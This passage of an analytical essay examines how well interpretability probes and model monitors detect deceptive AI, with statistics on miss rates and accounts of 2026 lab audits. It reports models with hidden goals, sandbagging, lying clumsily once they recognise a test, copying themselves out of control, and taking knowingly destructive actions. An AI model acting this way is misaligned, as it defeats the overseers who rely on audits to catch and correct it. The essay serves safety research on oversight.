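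This enthusiasm doesn't extend to claims of high reliability. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) rejects an argument he once accepted, that only interpretability can make safeguards highly reliable because a deceptive model can fake its words more easily than its thoughts. The argument sets a strict standard only for tests of a model's outputs, though interpretability tools also miss things. When a reader pointed to the 95% to 99% detection rates that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported, Nanda replied that it would be shocking if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models. Nanda supports using probes because several imperfect methods together catch more than any one alone, provided that they fail on different cases.

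### Where the cost of understanding goes

To count a monitor's hits and misses, someone has to know which statements were lies, and the text often doesn't show this. An officer can check a sniffer dog by opening the suitcases it stops at and a random sample of those it ignores, but when a model denies having a hidden goal, there is nothing comparable to inspect.

Someone who builds a probe without understanding the mechanism may only be postponing that work until the probe has to be validated. A probe trained on instructed lies can learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie, and a model organism may only be repeating behaviour it was trained to produce. To interpret a high score, researchers also need to know how high honest models with similar training score, because different training methods can change the length and style of a model's answers, which can change its scores.

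This problem mostly doesn't affect monitors for misuse. A person can usually tell from the text whether a user wants help with a cyberattack, so Kramár and colleagues could label their examples without looking inside Gemini. The success of such probes shows that simple classifiers can work in a large commercial system, but not that anyone can validate an honesty monitor equally well.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still fail on real strategic deception. A companion piece reports significant conceptual problems with naive approaches to detecting deception. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for flaws in their own proxy tasks and test on different kinds of data, but this finds only the failures somebody has thought of.

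A monitor that nobody can fully check probably still lowers the risk a little for a company that would otherwise have no monitor. This no longer holds if the company drops another safeguard because the monitor has flagged nothing.

### The case for more ambitious work

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal that the DeepMind team gave up. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. With a proper debugger, the programmer can see at once that several assumptions were wrong. Such a tool would help most when many hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as when an auditor is trying to decide whether a model is scheming or merely confused.

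Gao also argues that understanding helps when conditions change. Someone who fixes a program by switching settings until it runs has no idea when the fix will stop working, whereas someone who understands the fix can expect it to keep working, or at least gets a warning before it fails. The warning is easier to get than the reassurance. As Pérez-González and Iranzo argued about extrapolation in general, a single known difference can justify a warning, while reassurance requires knowing nearly everything that could go wrong.

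Gao cites the shrinking size of the circuits researchers can isolate as evidence of progress. In 2022, an account of one simple behaviour needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the feed-forward parts. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, they do this in models they train from scratch to have few connections, not in models people already use. Gao also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest proposed measures of understanding.

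A commenter on the essay doubts that the goal is attainable. The commenter argues that to answer a question about a model with certainty, researchers would have to show that no hidden structure in the network invalidates the answer. They could settle for a strong but incomplete argument, but even that is difficult when networks repair themselves after damage, and the ambitious programme would then differ little from the pragmatic one. For honesty monitors, the hidden structure would be another way for the model to lie.

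One reader of Nanda's essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Another replied that existing explanations capture something like 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that they address.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* instead argues that measuring progress by task performance rewards work that beats a simple baseline, whether or not it explains anything. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which puts activations into words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the text may describe thoughts the model never had. The essay concludes that the method fails both as an explanation and as a practical tool. The second conclusion seems too harsh, since auditors using these texts found a hidden motivation at least four times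 as often as auditors without them.

### Two hopes and two standards of proof

How much of this matters depends on what an auditor wants from a monitor. Cooney and colleagues give reasons for pursuing each of their two hopes. They support the weak hope, in which a lie detector is one auditing tool among several, by pointing out that developers mainly need to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. Someone could probably also train a model to have bad goals without being aware of them. Such a model would deny those goals sincerely, so auditors would need other tools even if they had a perfect lie detector.

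Their argument for the strong hope, under which a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, is that the most dangerous models may have to be aware of their goals. A model could hardly pursue a complicated plan across many conversations without knowing what the plan is for. An auditor would also learn more from evidence of that awareness than from a single harmful act, which might be a mistake the model is unlikely to repeat.

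A mediocre monitor can be enough for the weak hope. Suppose a monitor catches 73.2% of lies, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe did on role-play once its threshold was corrected, and flags 1% of honest statements. In the earlier example of a million statements with 100 lies, it would flag about 73 lies and 9,999 honest statements, so roughly one flagged statement in 138 would be a lie. An auditor who read 1,000 flagged statements at random would find about seven lies, which may be enough to learn that the model lies and what it lies about.

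A slower monitor could check the probe's alarms before people read them. If it kept 90% of the flagged lies and 2% of the flagged honest statements, people would have about 266 alarms to read, and a quarter of them would be lies. This assumes that the two monitors don't tend to wrongly flag the same honest statements. The combination would also miss 34 of the 100 lies, including all those the probe didn't flag, because the slower monitor would never check them.

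The strong hope depends on those missed lies, because the auditor wants to conclude something from a monitor's silence. Let p be the probability, before any questioning, that a model has a hidden goal and knows it. Let m be the monitor's miss rate and f its false-positive rate. Assume that a model with the goal always denies it. If the monitor raises no alarm at the denial, the remaining probability is

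p·m / ( p·m + (1 − p)·(1 − f) )

If the prior probability of a lie (p) is 20%, and the monitor misses 26.8% of lies (m) and flags 1% of honest statements (f), the absence of a flag lowers the probability of a lie to 6.3%. For the hidden goals that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, the median miss rate was 60% at a 2% false alarm rate. With those rates, the absence of a flag would lower the probability from 20% to only about 13%. If the monitor flagged lies and honest statements equally often, the probability would stay at 20%. Asking the same question again helps little if the monitor misses the same lie every time.

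Cooney and colleagues sketch the argument an auditor would need to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal to copy itself out of its developer's control". The argument depends on an estimate of the miss rate, which would have to be below about 21% here, and on assumptions about how well that estimate carries over from tests to real use. They don't think anyone can currently make this argument with high confidence. After extensive tuning, their best probe for one strong model, GLM 5.1, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91, and it was tested on lies the researchers had prompted.

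### What a perfect test result can establish

Suppose a future monitor catches every lie in a test. If its true miss rate is m and the n test lies are independent, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

If a monitor catches all 300 lies in a test, we can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of lies. This follows from what statisticians call the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/n when a monitor catches all n lies. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

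The rule covers only the kinds of lie that the test sampled. Let u be the share of lies in actual use that belong to other kinds. The test contains no information about those, so in the worst case the monitor misses all of them, and the bound becomes

(1 − u)·3/n + u

| Test lies, none missed | Bound for the kinds tested | Bound if 10% of lies in use are of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 18.6% |
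| 300 | 1.0% | 10.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10.1% |

Collecting more lies of the same kinds never brings the last column below 10%. The test can't measure u, so an auditor has to estimate it from other evidence, such as knowledge of how models come to lie. Understanding the mechanism could also help directly if researchers could use it to show that the untested lies pass through the signal the monitor reads. The results for tested lies would then apply to the untested ones too.

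Auditors can also easily overstate n, the number of independent cases. A thousand denials from one model organism are mostly the same lie in different words. If a monitor caught every lie told by Cooney and colleagues' 13 organisms, and each organism counted as one independent case, the auditor could conclude only that the monitor fails on at most about 21% of such organisms. Even 13 is too high a count, because the organisms share seven hidden behaviours and come from two closely related base models.

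### Proving a belief is already lie detection

The calculations assume that the test lies are labelled correctly. For the strong hope, the researchers who build a test model must show that it believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because finding out what a model believes when it says otherwise is what a lie detector does. The researchers can only use lies that some method has already detected.

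Suppose, for example, that 100 models each tell the same number of lies. Sixty reveal their real belief in their written reasoning, and 40 never do. A detector catches 90% of the lies from the first group and 30% of those from the second. A test that uses only lies verified through written reasoning would report a detection rate of 90%, but the detector catches only 66% of all the lies.

Many earlier tests didn't get as far as this problem. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found that the builders of three had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One of those teams wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Other builders looked for evidence of belief but couldn't rule out that the models had learned a reflex.

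Cooney and colleagues used their own model organisms' written reasoning to label lies. Because they had trained the organisms on such reasoning, they also tested whether the beliefs appeared in tasks unlike those in training, and the results are good evidence that the beliefs are real. The models that secretly assumed a user's gender used that assumption in 60% of relevant new tasks with one base model and 78% with the other. The models that deliberately did badly at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems, including one disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle.

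The test is fair to a detector that doesn't read the reasoning, at least for models of this kind. But Cooney and colleagues suspect that lies that one method can detect may also be easier for other methods to detect, and nobody has measured how strong this effect is. Smith and colleagues similarly consider the proposed workarounds for the shortage of reliable labels valuable but insufficient by themselves.

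### Whether mechanistic evidence breaks the circle

Internal evidence could in principle show that a model holds a belief it never states. For example, one model organism believes its user is a woman and translates "I went" into French with a feminine ending. Researchers could look for the internal state that represents the user's gender and check that changing it changes the ending. They could then read the same state while the model denies knowing the user's gender. If the state is present, they have evidence that the model is lying, without needing a confession or written reasoning. They could find the state using labels from ordinary translations, which are easy to collect.

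This would widen the range of lies in a test, but researchers would still need the missing labels to show that the model takes its denial to be false. The presence of the information during the denial doesn't show this, because the model might answer "I don't know" to any question about gender by reflex, without using that information. Changing the relevant state won't settle the matter, because a lying model would give the same answer. Even if researchers erased its knowledge of the user's gender, it would still say "I don't know", which would then be true. To tell a lie from a reflex, researchers need to know how the two differ in the activations, and for that they need labeled examples of each.

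So mechanistic evidence lets researchers replace some of the labelled lies they need with labelled beliefs, which are much easier to get, but they still need some labelled lies. Cooney and colleagues list internal evidence as one of three ways to verify a model's belief, alongside the model's behaviour and how its builders gave it the belief. They warn that current tools seldom provide internal evidence that is reliable and general enough.

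Two other problems would remain even with perfect labels. A capable model might recognise that researchers are testing a lie detector and deliberately lie clumsily during the test, then more skilfully later. Training a leading model also puts far more pressure on its behaviour than a small team of test builders can, so real lies may be harder to detect than the best imitations. Cooney and colleagues suggest letting the builders train models directly against the detector, but they haven't yet done this.

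### What laboratories relied on in 2026

Researchers from AI companies, government institutes and universities discussed standards for deception detectors at a workshop in February 2026. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports near-unanimous support for requiring researchers to explain in their papers how they know that a model is lying and what assumptions their method depends on. Twelve of fifteen voters also wanted to require evidence of how well a method transfers to other kinds of cases. Participants didn't want to require an account of what a detector actually measures, which they considered extremely useful but generally very difficult to provide. Nine of sixteen voters opposed even recommending tests under training pressure, mostly because they saw this as a separate research problem. Participants agreed that a system card, the document in which a company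 describes a model's safety, should meet a higher standard than a research paper.

Anthropic's documents give the most detail about internal evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" several interpretability methods as practical tools in an alignment assessment, including attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that the company also used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the tools found features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes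 takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicate it knows at the time that these actions are transgressive.

In the last two cases, researchers looked inside a model to learn more about misbehaviour. Google DeepMind recommends this use in particular, and calls it "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". An investigator who wants to know whether a model planted a security flaw on purpose needs evidence about one event. To clear the model of all hidden goals, the investigator would have to show that the entire network contains none. Google DeepMind's researchers think interpretability is good for suggesting explanations but weak on completeness and precision, so they choose uses that don't require high confidence.

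A company that releases a model still has to address whether it has hidden goals. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called it "very unlikely" that the models it covers have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. Its four supporting arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way the company trained these models, and its alignment assessment. None of the report's eight main claims concerns a lie detector. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

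Evidence about models' behaviour, rather than their beliefs, did change Anthropic's overall assessment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low" because, as the August report explains, recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations increased uncertainty.

OpenAI relies heavily on a language model as a monitor. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes how GPT-5.4 reviews tens of millions of records of the company's internal coding agents and flags misbehaviour, including deception, within 30 minutes. It found every incident that employees had reported, and others they had missed. This is a good record of the kind pragmatists ask for, but it has the limit that the rule of three makes explicit, because employees could report only the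 incidents they were able to notice.

By November, Anthropic was having an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript from the automated tests of Mythos 5.2, and a judge rated the internal evidence the investigator found from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 meant that the evidence for a state was weak, or that the state was present but unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more meant that the evidence linked the state to a concrete choice. The scale comes close to separating decodability from causal use, although the score is a judge's opinion about the link and not the result of an ablation.

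Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of the transcripts for treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, we can't tell how far a clean record in these tests would carry over to situations the model believes are real.
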